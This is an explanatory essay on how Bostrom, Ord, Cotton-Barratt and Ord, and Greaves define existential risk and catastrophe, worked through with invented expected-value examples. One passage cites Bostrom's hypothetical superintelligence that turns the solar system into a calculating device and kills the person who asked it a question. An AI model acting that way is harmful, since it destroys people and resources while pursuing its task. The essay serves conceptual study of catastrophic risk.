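# Bostrom's definition of existential risk and its rivals: what "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" means

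## What Bostrom's definition says, word by word

An existential risk is a risk that something will end humanity's future or permanently ruin it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense in 2002, and writers on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence now use it to distinguish the very worst disasters from other terrible ones. Extinction is the obvious case, but the term also covers disasters that people survive. These are harder to classify, because someone has to decide how bad the outcome must be to count.

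Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second phrase covers outcomes that other terms don't describe well, such as a world government that watches everyone and that nobody can ever overthrow. Such a government need not kill anyone, so "extinction" is the wrong word, and "global catastrophe" would group it with wars and recessions from which people recover.

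What counts as an existential risk matters because Bostrom attached a rule of thumb to the category. The rule, called Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who follows it will prioritize a threat that counts as existential over almost anything that doesn't.

An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe will happen. Writers often blur the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives the example of a paper that estimates the odds of a pandemic "causing an existential risk", which literally means the chance of a chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's sentence defines the risk, and Greaves (2023) derives the definition of the catastrophe from it in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

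### The grid behind the definition

Bostrom arrived at the definition by sorting risks on two axes. Scope is the size of the group in danger. Intensity is how badly the harm would hit each member of it: people can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways of coping, and from a terminal one they cannot. (Probability is a third dimension, which Bostrom lays over the other two.)

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
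|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" harms include those that leave the victims alive but damaged beyond recovery, with far less "potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". For one person, Bostrom's examples are permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. For a people, permanent enslavement would qualify. An existential catastrophe that leaves survivors does the same kind of harm to the whole species.

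In the grid, then, potential is judged by the life that the victims themselves want. The definition gives no such standard for "its potential". Perhaps Bostrom meant the same standard to apply there, but a species has no single aspiration, and most of the people whose prospects are at stake have not been born.

### The clause, one word at a time

"Permanently" excludes any catastrophe from which humanity could recover, however many people it kills. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but still an endurable risk on the global scale, since humanity could eventually recover. He treats a conventional world war, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, and a temporary worldwide dark age the same way. He adds that such events may well be terminal for the cities and persecuted groups they strike.

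Nobody alive when a regime takes power could confirm that it will last forever. This matters little for judgements of *risk*, because Bostrom uses subjective probability, the best estimate people can make from what they know. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk. By the same reasoning, a dictatorship can pose an existential risk even if nobody knows how long it will last. It is harder to say whether a dictatorship already in power, with a slim chance of escape, *is* an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) builds a rival definition around that case.

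Bostrom gives no threshold for "drastically". His neighbouring phrases, such as "extremely narrow band" and "minuscule degree", suggest that nearly all the potential must be lost. Yet when he discusses a future in which more efficient ways of life slowly displace valued ones, he says only that it would qualify if the lost potential were great enough. The word most naturally refers to a proportion, but at this scale a loss can be enormous in absolute terms and still be a small proportion. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates that at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length are possible if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it sustainably. An event that removed a tenth of them would prevent 10<sup>15</sup> lives, about ten thousand times the number of people who have lived so far, yet it is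 doubtful that losing a tenth of one's potential is "drastic".

"Curtail" describes a loss relative to what could have been, so the loss can occur without anyone alive suffering. The clearest example in the 2002 paper is "technological arrest", in which the step to a far more advanced society turns out to be so difficult that humanity never takes it. Bostrom lists this as an existential disaster even though it would not happen on any particular day and, as he concedes in a note, human activity could not properly be called its cause. But "curtail" fits this example awkwardly, because if the step really is too hard for humanity ever to take, one may doubt that it was ever part of humanity's potential.

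"Its" refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom prefers this phrase to *Homo sapiens* because, as he explained in 2013, the boundaries of a biological species need not match what people have reason to value. Descendants who could no longer interbreed with present-day humans might be a great improvement on them, and permanently preventing that kind of change might itself be a catastrophe. He uses "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.

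This breadth complicates one of Bostrom's own examples. His 2002 extinction scenarios include a badly programmed superintelligence that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. The machine would originate on Earth and presumably be capable of science and technology, so on a literal reading, Earth-originating intelligent life survives as the machine. Bostrom clearly wants the case to count. If it does, it counts because potential is lost, so the definition needs its clause about potential even for a case that looks like straightforward extinction. Convergence Analysis prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants" for a different reason. An unrelated intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans had gone, and Bostrom's words would seem to include it.

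Bostrom never defines "potential", as Convergence Analysis also observes. The closest he comes to an explanation is how he uses the idea when he sorts existential risks into kinds.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The 2002 paper has four categories, with names that Bostrom adapted partly from T. S. Eliot.

- In a **bang**, Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or design. A terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads silently for a long time and then kills nearly everyone it infects.
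- In a **crunch**, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. Civilization might collapse, for instance, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because their ancestors had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals.
- In a **shriek**, some form of posthumanity does arrive, but it is a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. An intolerant world government might have every advanced technology at its disposal and choose to realize only a few of the good things that a posthuman world could contain.
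- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilization arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, towards a state in which the things people value have all but disappeared. Competition among minds that can copy themselves almost instantly might favour those that spend nothing on play or any other unproductive activity.

Of Bostrom's four categories, only bangs are extinctions by definition. Crunches and shrieks leave someone alive, and so do typical whimpers, though Bostrom also counts the slow destruction of a future intergalactic civilization by hostile aliens as a whimper. Without the clause about potential, the other three categories would have no place in the definition. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a "substantial probability".

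Bostrom measures lost potential differently in each category. A crunch is a failure to reach posthumanity, a shriek is a shortfall from what is "possible and desirable", and a whimper is the loss of "the things we value". He admits that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Suppose that a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive today. Then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of those people would have died by then, barring a breakthrough in life extension or the wide use of cryonics. Bostrom calls this a "profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about value, and leaves it unresolved.

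### The rewordings of 2013 and 2020

In Bostrom's 2013 definition, an existential risk threatens the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic ...". This version keeps most of the 2002 definition. The changes that matter are that it adds "premature", replaces "curtail" with "destruction", and adds "for desirable future development".

"Premature" means before technological maturity, Bostrom's term for productive power and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He needs the word because everything dies eventually, at the latest in the heat death of the universe. If humanity had realized a reasonably large part of its potential by then, he would call it an "existential success". He made much the same exemption in 2002, but only in a remark about the category he called "whimpers".

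He also changed how he classified extinctions that might be for the best, and perhaps his view of them. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction, including those that some theories of value would rate as relatively benign. This made the extinction half of the definition neutral about value, while the 2013 version also added the word "desirable" to the other half.

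That addition specifies what the potential is for. Humanity also has the potential to build worse weapons and crueller prisons, and under the 2002 wording, permanently losing that potential would have to count as a curtailment too. But the addition also means that whoever applies the definition must judge which developments are desirable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat the phrase as a placeholder for whatever people care about and want in the world, which is also how they use "value" in their own definition.

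The change from "curtail" to "destruction" seems to make the test stricter, since curtailing something can leave part of it intact, but it is not clear that Bostrom intended this. Later in the same paper he restates the clause as the permanent and drastic "failure of that life to realize its potential", which is a different idea. Humanity could acquire every technology it wants, keep all its options open for as long as the universe allows, and never do much good with any of them. It would then have failed to realize its potential, even though nothing had destroyed that potential. Bostrom's new classification is closer to the "failure" wording in that it includes a class of futures in which humanity develops mature technology but does not put it to good use. But he also requires that nobody could feasibly correct the flaw, which makes the class more like destruction. Convergence Analysis treats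 the case where humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well as a separate question.

Bostrom also redrew the grid. Scope now extends through time, up to "pan-generational" harms, which affect all or almost all future generations. The top level of severity is now "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. An existential risk must be both pan-generational and crushing. This is tidier than the earlier label "terminal", which combined how severe a disaster is with how long the damage lasts. But the new grid fits poorly with one of the paper's own examples, a future in which progress permanently levels off somewhat above today's level. Nobody in that future would have to live worse than people do now, so their condition is crushing only compared with the lives they might have had.

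In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because, as Greaves explains, extinction would also destroy that potential. For Ord, losing that potential means lock-in, a bad state of affairs that has become effectively permanent. This could be a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization is intact but terrible.

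Ord's definition drops the words "permanently" and "drastically", but both conditions still apply. He excludes new dark ages because they would pass, and Greaves confirms that he intends a condition of permanence. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he leaves the threshold vague but says that the greater part of the potential must be gone, with very little remaining. A case can still qualify if there is a remote chance of recovery. Ord also counts any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to as part of "humanity", but his reason differs from Bostrom's. Humans matter to his definition because they are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons and can therefore push the world towards what is best.

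Ord's version is easier to remember, but applying it always requires a theory of "potential", whereas a reader of Bostrom's 2013 paper can classify premature extinction without one. Under Bostrom's wording, someone who believes that humanity's future would hold more suffering than happiness must still call premature extinction an existential catastrophe, though they might welcome it. Under Ord's, the answer depends on whether "potential" means the best that humanity could do or the good that one should expect from it.

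### Expected value

The "good that one should expect" is the expected value of the future, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose only two futures are possible: a flourishing one worth 100 units, with a probability of 80 per cent, and immediate extinction, worth nothing, with a probability of 20 per cent. The expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. This figure is an average weighted by probability, and neither possible future is worth 80.

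Bostrom's case for giving priority to existential risk rests on the same arithmetic. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point lowers its probability by 10<sup>-8</sup>. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, the expected gain is 10<sup>8</sup>, or a hundred million lives.

If an event halves the chance of the flourishing future, from 80 per cent to 40, expected value falls from 80 to 40, although the best future still within reach is worth 100, as before. The event has destroyed half the expected value when judged *ex ante*, by the prospects at the time, but it may have done no harm when judged *ex post*, by how things turn out, because the flourishing future may still arrive.

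## Testing a loss that might be reversed: Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted a definition that could handle disasters of this kind, which ruin humanity's prospects but might still be reversed. In a four-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, they test three definitions in turn on imaginary dictatorships.

The first definition counts only extinction, describing an existential catastrophe as an event that ends the existence of "our descendants". Cotton-Barratt and Ord like its clarity but reject it because of what they call Example A. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and nobody has any chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades, and everyone dies. Under this definition, the eruption is the existential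 catastrophe. Yet the regime's takeover did most of the damage, and after that it was only a matter of time before something drove humanity extinct.

Bostrom's definition gives the answer they want. They quote the 2013 wording, not that of 2002, so the test is whether the takeover was a "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development. It plainly was. (Strictly speaking, the eruption would be an existential catastrophe too, because the 2013 wording covers every premature extinction. The only way out is to suppose that the regime had already reached technological maturity.)

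Example B differs only in that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that Bostrom's definition gives no clear verdict here, and that either answer has strange consequences. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out exactly the kind of event that people worried about existential risk are trying to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, then the "permanent" loss was temporary. They say the problem arises because "potential isn't binary", meaning that people can lose most of it and keep a little.

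Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that entering the regime seems to "curtail" humanity's potential without eliminating it. Bostrom's 2002 definition uses the same verb, but it also requires the loss to be permanent, so it does no better than his later wording with a regime that might fall.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". A regime that people have only a slight chance of escaping therefore counts as a catastrophe immediately, however long it ends up lasting. In an online discussion of the report, they explained that the probabilities have to be objective, because otherwise learning bad news could itself be a catastrophe. A footnote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of learning that the universe is much smaller than one thought.

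### The dictatorship in numbers

We can test the definition with invented numbers. As before, there is an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 100, so the expected value is 80. We also assume that permanent dictatorship, like extinction, is worth nothing. Then a regime takes over, leaving a 5 per cent chance that people will escape and regain their earlier prospects. Expected value falls to 0.05 × 80 = 4.

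| Event (all figures invented) | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with a 5% chance of escape | 80 | 4 | 95% loss |
| The last hope of escape disappears | 4 | 0 | 100% loss |
| People escape | 4 | 80 | 20 times as much |
| Takeover with a 30% chance of escape | 80 | 24 | 70% loss |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the loss of the last hope as a second existential catastrophe, because it removes most of the value that remained. The takeover removed 76 units of value and the loss of hope only 4, although the second loss is a larger percentage of what remained just before it. Anyone who uses the definition to set priorities needs to look at both the units lost and the percentage. In this example, preventing the takeover is worth nineteen times as much as keeping the escape route open afterwards.

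A takeover with a 30 per cent chance of escape counts as an existential catastrophe if "a large fraction" means at least 50 per cent, but not if it means at least 90. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give no figure. An early version of their definition required the loss of "most expected value", which would have set the threshold at one half. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 would also be reasonable, and a commenter on *Against Maxipok* assumes something like 90. Greaves doesn't mind the vagueness, since the concept is vague in the same way. That seems right, but it means two people can agree on every fact about the regime, and on what everything is worth, and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe has happened.

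The example also simplifies by treating permanent dictatorship as no better than extinction. If life under the regime were worth 30, a takeover with a 5 per cent chance of escape would leave an expected value of 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 30 = 32.5. The loss would be 59 per cent instead of 95, even though the chance of escape is the same. So the verdict depends on how bad the regime is as well as how long it is likely to last. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of Maxipok, discusses the general point that futures need not be either extremely good or nearly worthless.

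Another problem is deciding what counts as one event. Suppose no regime ever seizes power, but ten separate setbacks over two centuries each remove a fifth of the remaining expected value. Expected value falls from 80 to less than 9, a loss of 89 per cent, yet no single setback comes close to even the lower threshold. Convergence Analysis argues that "existential catastrophe" should cover slow disasters, including those that nobody recognizes as disasters. Ord dates a catastrophe with delayed effects, such as climate change, to the point of no return, but a steady decline may have no such point. If we treat the whole two centuries as a single event, whether an existential catastrophe occurred depends on how we divide up history.

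Readers of the 2015 report also worried about its use of expected value, which averages over possible futures. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 10,000, in which humanity settles the galaxy, and a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 1, expected value is about 101, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely future. If something rules that future out, about 99 per cent of expected value disappears, even though people will live just as they almost certainly would have anyway. One commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's announcement doubted that this was a catastrophe. Another replied that Bostrom has exactly this case in mind, in which a small chance of colonizing the galaxy accounts for much of what is at stake. That is fair to Bostrom, who counts a permanent plateau as an existential catastrophe even if life on it is good, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that such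 a plateau is a catastrophe.

A colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, whose comments appear alongside *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, pointed out that expected value can be infinite or undefined if there is no limit to how good the future could be and the chances of the best outcomes shrink slowly enough. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of a future worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If an event halves each of these chances and leaves a 1/2 chance of extinction, the expected value is still infinite. The event is obviously terrible, but no one can say what fraction of expected value it has destroyed.

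The same writer suggests comparing the whole range of outcomes instead of the average. If, for every level of value, an event lowers the chance of doing at least that well, then it has made the future worse, whatever the average is. This method, which statisticians call stochastic dominance, handles the infinite case. But it shows only that the future has become worse, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition depends on how much worse.

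### Eucatastrophe and existential hope

When people escape from the regime, expected value jumps from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event like this, which makes expected value much higher than before, an existential eucatastrophe, and they call the chance of such an event existential hope. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. According to the comments on *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's earlier drafts used only "existential eucatastrophe", but most people would have seen "catastrophe" in it and assumed it meant something bad.

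Their example from the past is the origin of life. Before life arose, the expected value of the Earth's future may have been tiny, because life could easily never have appeared. Afterwards it may have been far greater. They say the same of multicellular life and of intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable, since expected value already accounts for anything certain to happen. More generally, they count passing any "great filter" as a eucatastrophe. The term is the economist Robin Hanson's, and it means a very unlikely step on the way from dead matter to an advanced civilization.

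Greaves defines a eucatastrophe as an increase in expected value comparable to, or greater than, the whole existing expected value, so one is possible only when prospects are fairly poor. In the invented example, humanity has an expected value of 80 before the takeover, and the best possible future is worth 100. Even guaranteeing that future would add only 20, a quarter of the existing expected value, so no event could be a eucatastrophe for this civilization.

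Cotton-Barratt and Ord remark that Bostrom's wording already covers eucatastrophes indirectly. It compares humanity with the best future it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find this unnatural because people think more easily about events than about things that never happen. If life could have arisen on some planet but didn't, it is much clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur than to speak of a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

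The lifeless planet fits Bostrom's definition only loosely, because that definition concerns intelligent life that already exists. But his "technological arrest" raises the same difficulty. It is a disaster that happens on no particular day, so it is hard to find an event that would count under the 2015 definition. Greaves makes a similar point about space. One might call the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet a eucatastrophe without calling the failure ever to found one a catastrophe, although a particular event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

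Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes. They think people already do both. Some try to identify and avert specific threats, which reduces existential risk. Others try to make the world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever obstacles come, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord say increases existential hope.

Greaves finds the connection between robust preparation and hope unclear. If the obstacles ahead are further dangers of catastrophe, preparing for them is an indirect way of reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt (2015) partly concedes this in *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, which gives government with a longer view as an example of something that might increase hope, but adds that the benefit would perhaps come from lower existential risk afterwards. The same difficulty arises when the report's online announcement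 classifies real organizations. It lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under risk and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, despite its name, under hope, but says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might belong under both if it is trying to build a safe AI.

Greaves also shows why reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope often coincide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is worth 100 if some development happens and 10 if it doesn't, and that the chance of it happening is 40 per cent. Expected value is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46. If the development happens, expected value more than doubles, which makes it a eucatastrophe. If it doesn't, expected value falls by 78 per cent, which is a catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold. Raising the chance of the development therefore reduces existential risk and increases existential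 hope at the same time.

Pursuing existential hope differs from reducing existential risk if success is already nearly certain, because success then adds little to expected value, while failure would still take most of it away. The two can also differ when "failure" just means that nothing happens. Outside such cases, hope seems to be less a separate goal than a different way of looking for things to do, which may still be useful. A commenter on the announcement argued that thinking about risks draws too much attention to strategies that tackle them directly, when it might be better to aim for a good intermediate state.

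### A catastrophe that ends

An obvious drawback of the 2015 definition is that a regime people later overthrow can still count as an existential catastrophe, even if it lasted only ten years and the recovery was complete. Bostrom would call a global dictatorship of that length endurable, however horrible. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the classification depends on the chance of escape at the start, so two regimes with identical histories could be classified differently because people were lucky to escape one of them.

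The same is true of disasters that humanity narrowly survives. When a reader asked for past examples of existential catastrophes, someone suggested the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which on one disputed account left about a thousand breeding pairs of humans alive. Another reader wasn't sure that Toba had caused the loss of most expected value, given that humanity recovered. The reply was that if extinction was, say, 90 per cent likely at the time, the eruption destroyed 90 per cent of expected value. Humanity's later recovery doesn't change that. But this nearly erases the difference between a risk and a catastrophe, because an event can be an existential catastrophe just by making extinction very likely.

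Greaves suggests describing a regime's takeover and later overthrow as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. People at the time were then right to think that avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, and things still turned out far better than they had reason to expect. People likewise call the fall of France in 1940 a catastrophe, though Allied armies liberated the country four years later. The existential case sounds odd because Bostrom's definition leads people to expect that the loss must be permanent.

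The alternative is to judge catastrophes *ex post*, by how they turn out. Greaves considers a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow, and notes that on an *ex post* definition its takeover has about a 99 per cent probability of being an existential catastrophe. If the regime later falls, the takeover wasn't an existential catastrophe. This is closer to the usual meaning of "permanent", and it needn't make anyone complacent, because existential risk is still a matter of probability. Preventing the takeover would reduce that risk on either definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also defines catastrophes by the outcome, and warns that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that a collapse is irreversible.

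But *ex post* definitions have odd results too. Suppose that someone helps a stranger across the road, that the slight delay changes which people are later born, and that one of them founds a permanent dictatorship a century later. Helping the stranger led to the loss of nearly all future value, so it seems to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could accept this, since nobody could have foreseen the result and calling it a catastrophe implies nothing about how to act. One could also require that the loss be reasonably predictable, but that would bring the definition close to one based on expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is better suited to deciding what to prevent, because people can apply it when the regime takes over. A historian looking back on a regime that fell has more reason to prefer an *ex post* definition.

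Greaves prefers a definition that uses expected value but again requires the loss to be permanent. Greaves supports this with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates more people this century than one would expect to live in all the time after 2200, and has them all tortured for life. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as that from extinction, so the 2015 definition counts this as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather keep the term for futures that are worse throughout.

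Restoring "permanent" could also bring back the problem with Example B. If the word describes what actually happens, a regime that is later overthrown again fails to count as an existential catastrophe. The word has to describe expectations at the time of the takeover, when people can expect every later period to go much worse than they could have expected before. On that reading, a takeover with a 5 per cent chance of escape counts even if people do escape, and the sadist's crime does not.

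### "Extinction risk" as the plainer term

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not think most conversations need these distinctions, since all three definitions often agree. They advise writers to say "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. Convergence Analysis gives the same advice. Sienicki and Sienicki follow the distinction between the two terms in their October 2026 paper on AI, using "existential AI risk" for outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future potential and "AI extinction risk" only for biological human extinction.

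Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as the point at which no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain, whereas the extinction-only definition in the 2015 report concerns the end of "our descendants". If humans gradually evolved into a new species that flourished for a million years, humanity would be extinct by the first definition but not the second. Sienicki and Sienicki class biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects, and they say that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification.

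## Choosing what "potential" measures: Greaves's analysis

Bostrom and Ord both define an existential catastrophe by the loss of potential, but neither explains how to measure potential. Ord left this open on purpose, declining in a note that Convergence Analysis quotes to say exactly how "the set of possible futures determines our potential". That makes the definition hard to use when someone needs a clear answer. Jhrosenberg, a member of a forecasting team, recalls that the team wanted to stay close to Ord's definition but struggled to write satisfying rules for deciding whether "destruction of humanity's longterm potential" had happened.

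In a 2024 paper in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, Greaves considers three things that "potential" might measure and concludes that only expected value is adequate.

### Three measures of one dictatorship

One way to measure potential is by the best future that is still possible, an idea that Greaves traces to an endnote in Ord's book. Potential in this sense can shrink but never grow, because a future that has become impossible stays impossible. In her example, someone who skips a party may permanently lose the chance of a life with the soulmate they would have met there. But a takeover by the regime that leaves people a 5 per cent chance of escape doesn't reduce potential in this sense, because a future worth 100 is still possible.

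Even extinction might not reduce potential in this sense, because, as Greaves points out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together, atom by atom. Counting only realistic possibilities would exclude such cases, but "realistic" here can only mean "probable enough", so the measure would still depend on probabilities. A cut-off doesn't help much either. Suppose we ignore any future with less than a 1 per cent chance. After the takeover, the flourishing future has a 4 per cent chance, so potential stays at 100. If the chance of escape were 1 per cent instead of 5, the flourishing future would have a 0.8 per cent chance, and potential would drop to zero.

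Expected value, by contrast, changes smoothly with the chance of escape. It falls from 80 to 4 when that chance is 5 per cent, and to 0.8 when it is 1 per cent.

The remaining option is to measure potential as expected value, assuming humanity acts as well as it can. This has some appeal because a person's potential is usually what they could achieve if they tried. Suppose that before the takeover, humanity's best efforts would give it a 95 per cent chance of the future worth 100. After the takeover, its best efforts would give it an 80 per cent chance of restoring those prospects. Potential therefore falls from 95 to 0.8 × 95 = 76.

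| What "potential" measures (figures invented) | Before takeover | After takeover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 | None |
| Expected value | 80 | 4 | 95% |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | 95 | 76 | 20% |

The loss is only 20 per cent because "everyone" includes the dictators, and the best thing they could do is give up power. Greaves rejects this measure because many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects people to act well.

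One could try to rescue it by assuming good conduct only from the regime's opponents. If their best efforts had a 10 per cent chance of success, potential would fall from 95 to 9.5, which looks about right. But we would then have to decide whose bad behaviour to assume, which is much harder when humanity ruins its prospects through widespread carelessness than when a tyrant is responsible.

Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that leaving the word out of the official definition would be less confusing. Some later writers have kept the word. *Beyond Existential Risk*, for example, cites her paper but uses Bostrom's 2013 wording.

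Bostrom's own usage doesn't fit the equivalence very well. When he writes in 2013 that there is potential for 10<sup>16</sup> human lives on Earth, he means how many there could be. He also estimates that the accessible universe could support the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> ordinary lives if minds ran on computers. He then multiplies this by a 1 per cent chance that the estimate is right to get an expected value, so potential here is only one input to expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord seem to notice both sides of this, since they say that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach, but also that his word "potential" requires something like assumptions about probabilities.

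### Potential that nobody uses

The equivalence is easiest to doubt when people keep their opportunities but waste them. A free and wealthy society might become complacent. Nothing prevents it from achieving a future worth 100, but there is only a 4 per cent chance that it will ever make the effort, and otherwise its future is worth nothing. Its expected value is 4, the same as under the dictatorship. On Greaves's account, an event that reduced a society's expected value from 80 to 4 in this way would be as much a catastrophe as the takeover.

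That isn't how people normally use the word "potential". Ord, in a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, compares a civilization that locks in its present state to a child whose parents choose not to educate it. The child may not suffer immediately, but it loses much of what it could have become. If a child instead got an excellent education and did nothing with it, we would say it was wasting its potential, which implies that the potential is still there.

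The distinction makes little difference to how much one should spend on prevention, since each event reduces expected value by 76 units. The chance that a later generation of the complacent society will change its mind is not a further reason to think that society is better off, because expected value already includes it. If there is a realistic hope of such a change, the society's chance of flourishing is higher than 4 per cent.

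Still, the ordinary sense of "potential" captures something that expected value doesn't. In the complacent society, expected value is 4, but it would be about 95 if people did their best. The gap of 91 shows how much depends on people behaving better than anyone expects, and suggests that persuasion might be worth trying. That is a reason to report both figures, but not a good reason to say that nothing terrible has happened as long as the opportunity remains.

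Treating potential as a capacity also has the odd result that an existential catastrophe might, in theory, not be bad at all. *Are existential risks just about humanity* accepts this, interpreting Ord's definition as being about humanity's potential "to cause morally valuable outcomes". If the complacent society died out, a capacity worth 95 would disappear, but the expected loss would be only 4.

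### Whose probabilities?

If potential is expected value, we need to decide which probabilities to use. In 2002, Bostrom used the "best current subjective estimate". He suggested in a note that betting odds might illustrate the idea, but added that betting on human extinction would be foolish because nobody could collect the winnings.

By 2013 Bostrom preferred to measure risk by the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer should have, given the evidence currently available. In this sense, a cave with no lion in it is still unsafe for someone who can't tell whether there is a lion. The observer must also allow for mistakes in the science. Suppose a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is badly flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 per cent. The observer should then put the probability at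 about one in 100,000, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the study is wrong.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose objective probabilities because of the problem with bad news. A reader of their report pointed out that with subjective probabilities, people could keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. But it was hard to say what made a probability objective. In the same discussion, a defender of the definition suggested something like an average of many hypothetical observers' subjective probabilities. When a reader objected that averaging opinions doesn't make them objective, the defender proposed imagining an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

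Greaves uses evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone has worked it out. This is close to Bostrom's ideal observer. It means that someone becoming gloomier about humanity's future because of a bad day or a tingle in the little finger doesn't count as a catastrophe. But evidential probabilities change when people learn something, so Greaves still has to deal with cases where people learn bad news.

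### Secret lock-in

Her test case is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else then finds out.

Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery is only how people learn of it. But if a catastrophe were simply a drop in expected value as the evidence changed, the discovery would count as one, and the takeover might not if nobody ever discovered it. Extinction would not count either, because nobody would be left to have any evidence.

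Greaves therefore takes the probabilities at one moment and asks how they would differ supposing that the event happens, rather than following them as they change over time. The two ways to do this, conditioning and counterfactual imaging, give different answers.

Suppose the evidence leaves 1,000 equally likely possibilities. In 200 of them the regime is permanent, so the future is worth nothing. In the other 800 escape is possible, and the future is worth 60 on average. The future's expected value is 0.8 × 60 = 48. Convincing evidence that the regime is permanent appears in 100 of the 200 cases where it is, and in 8 of the 800 where it isn't (perhaps because someone forged a document).

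Conditioning on the discovery means excluding every case without it. That leaves 108 cases, and escape is possible in only 8 of them. Expected value falls by 91 per cent, to about 4, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

Under **counterfactual imaging**, we keep all 1,000 cases and work out what would be true in each if the discovery happened. Finding a document wouldn't change how the regime was built, so the regime is still permanent in 200 cases and escapable in 800, although in those 800 the document is misleading. Expected value stays at 48, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

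One might object that if people found such evidence, the regime probably would be permanent. Greaves replies that this inference runs backwards from an effect to its cause, whereas under imaging only the event's effects count. Expected value would still fall under imaging if the news itself did harm, for example by making the resistance give up in despair when it could have won.

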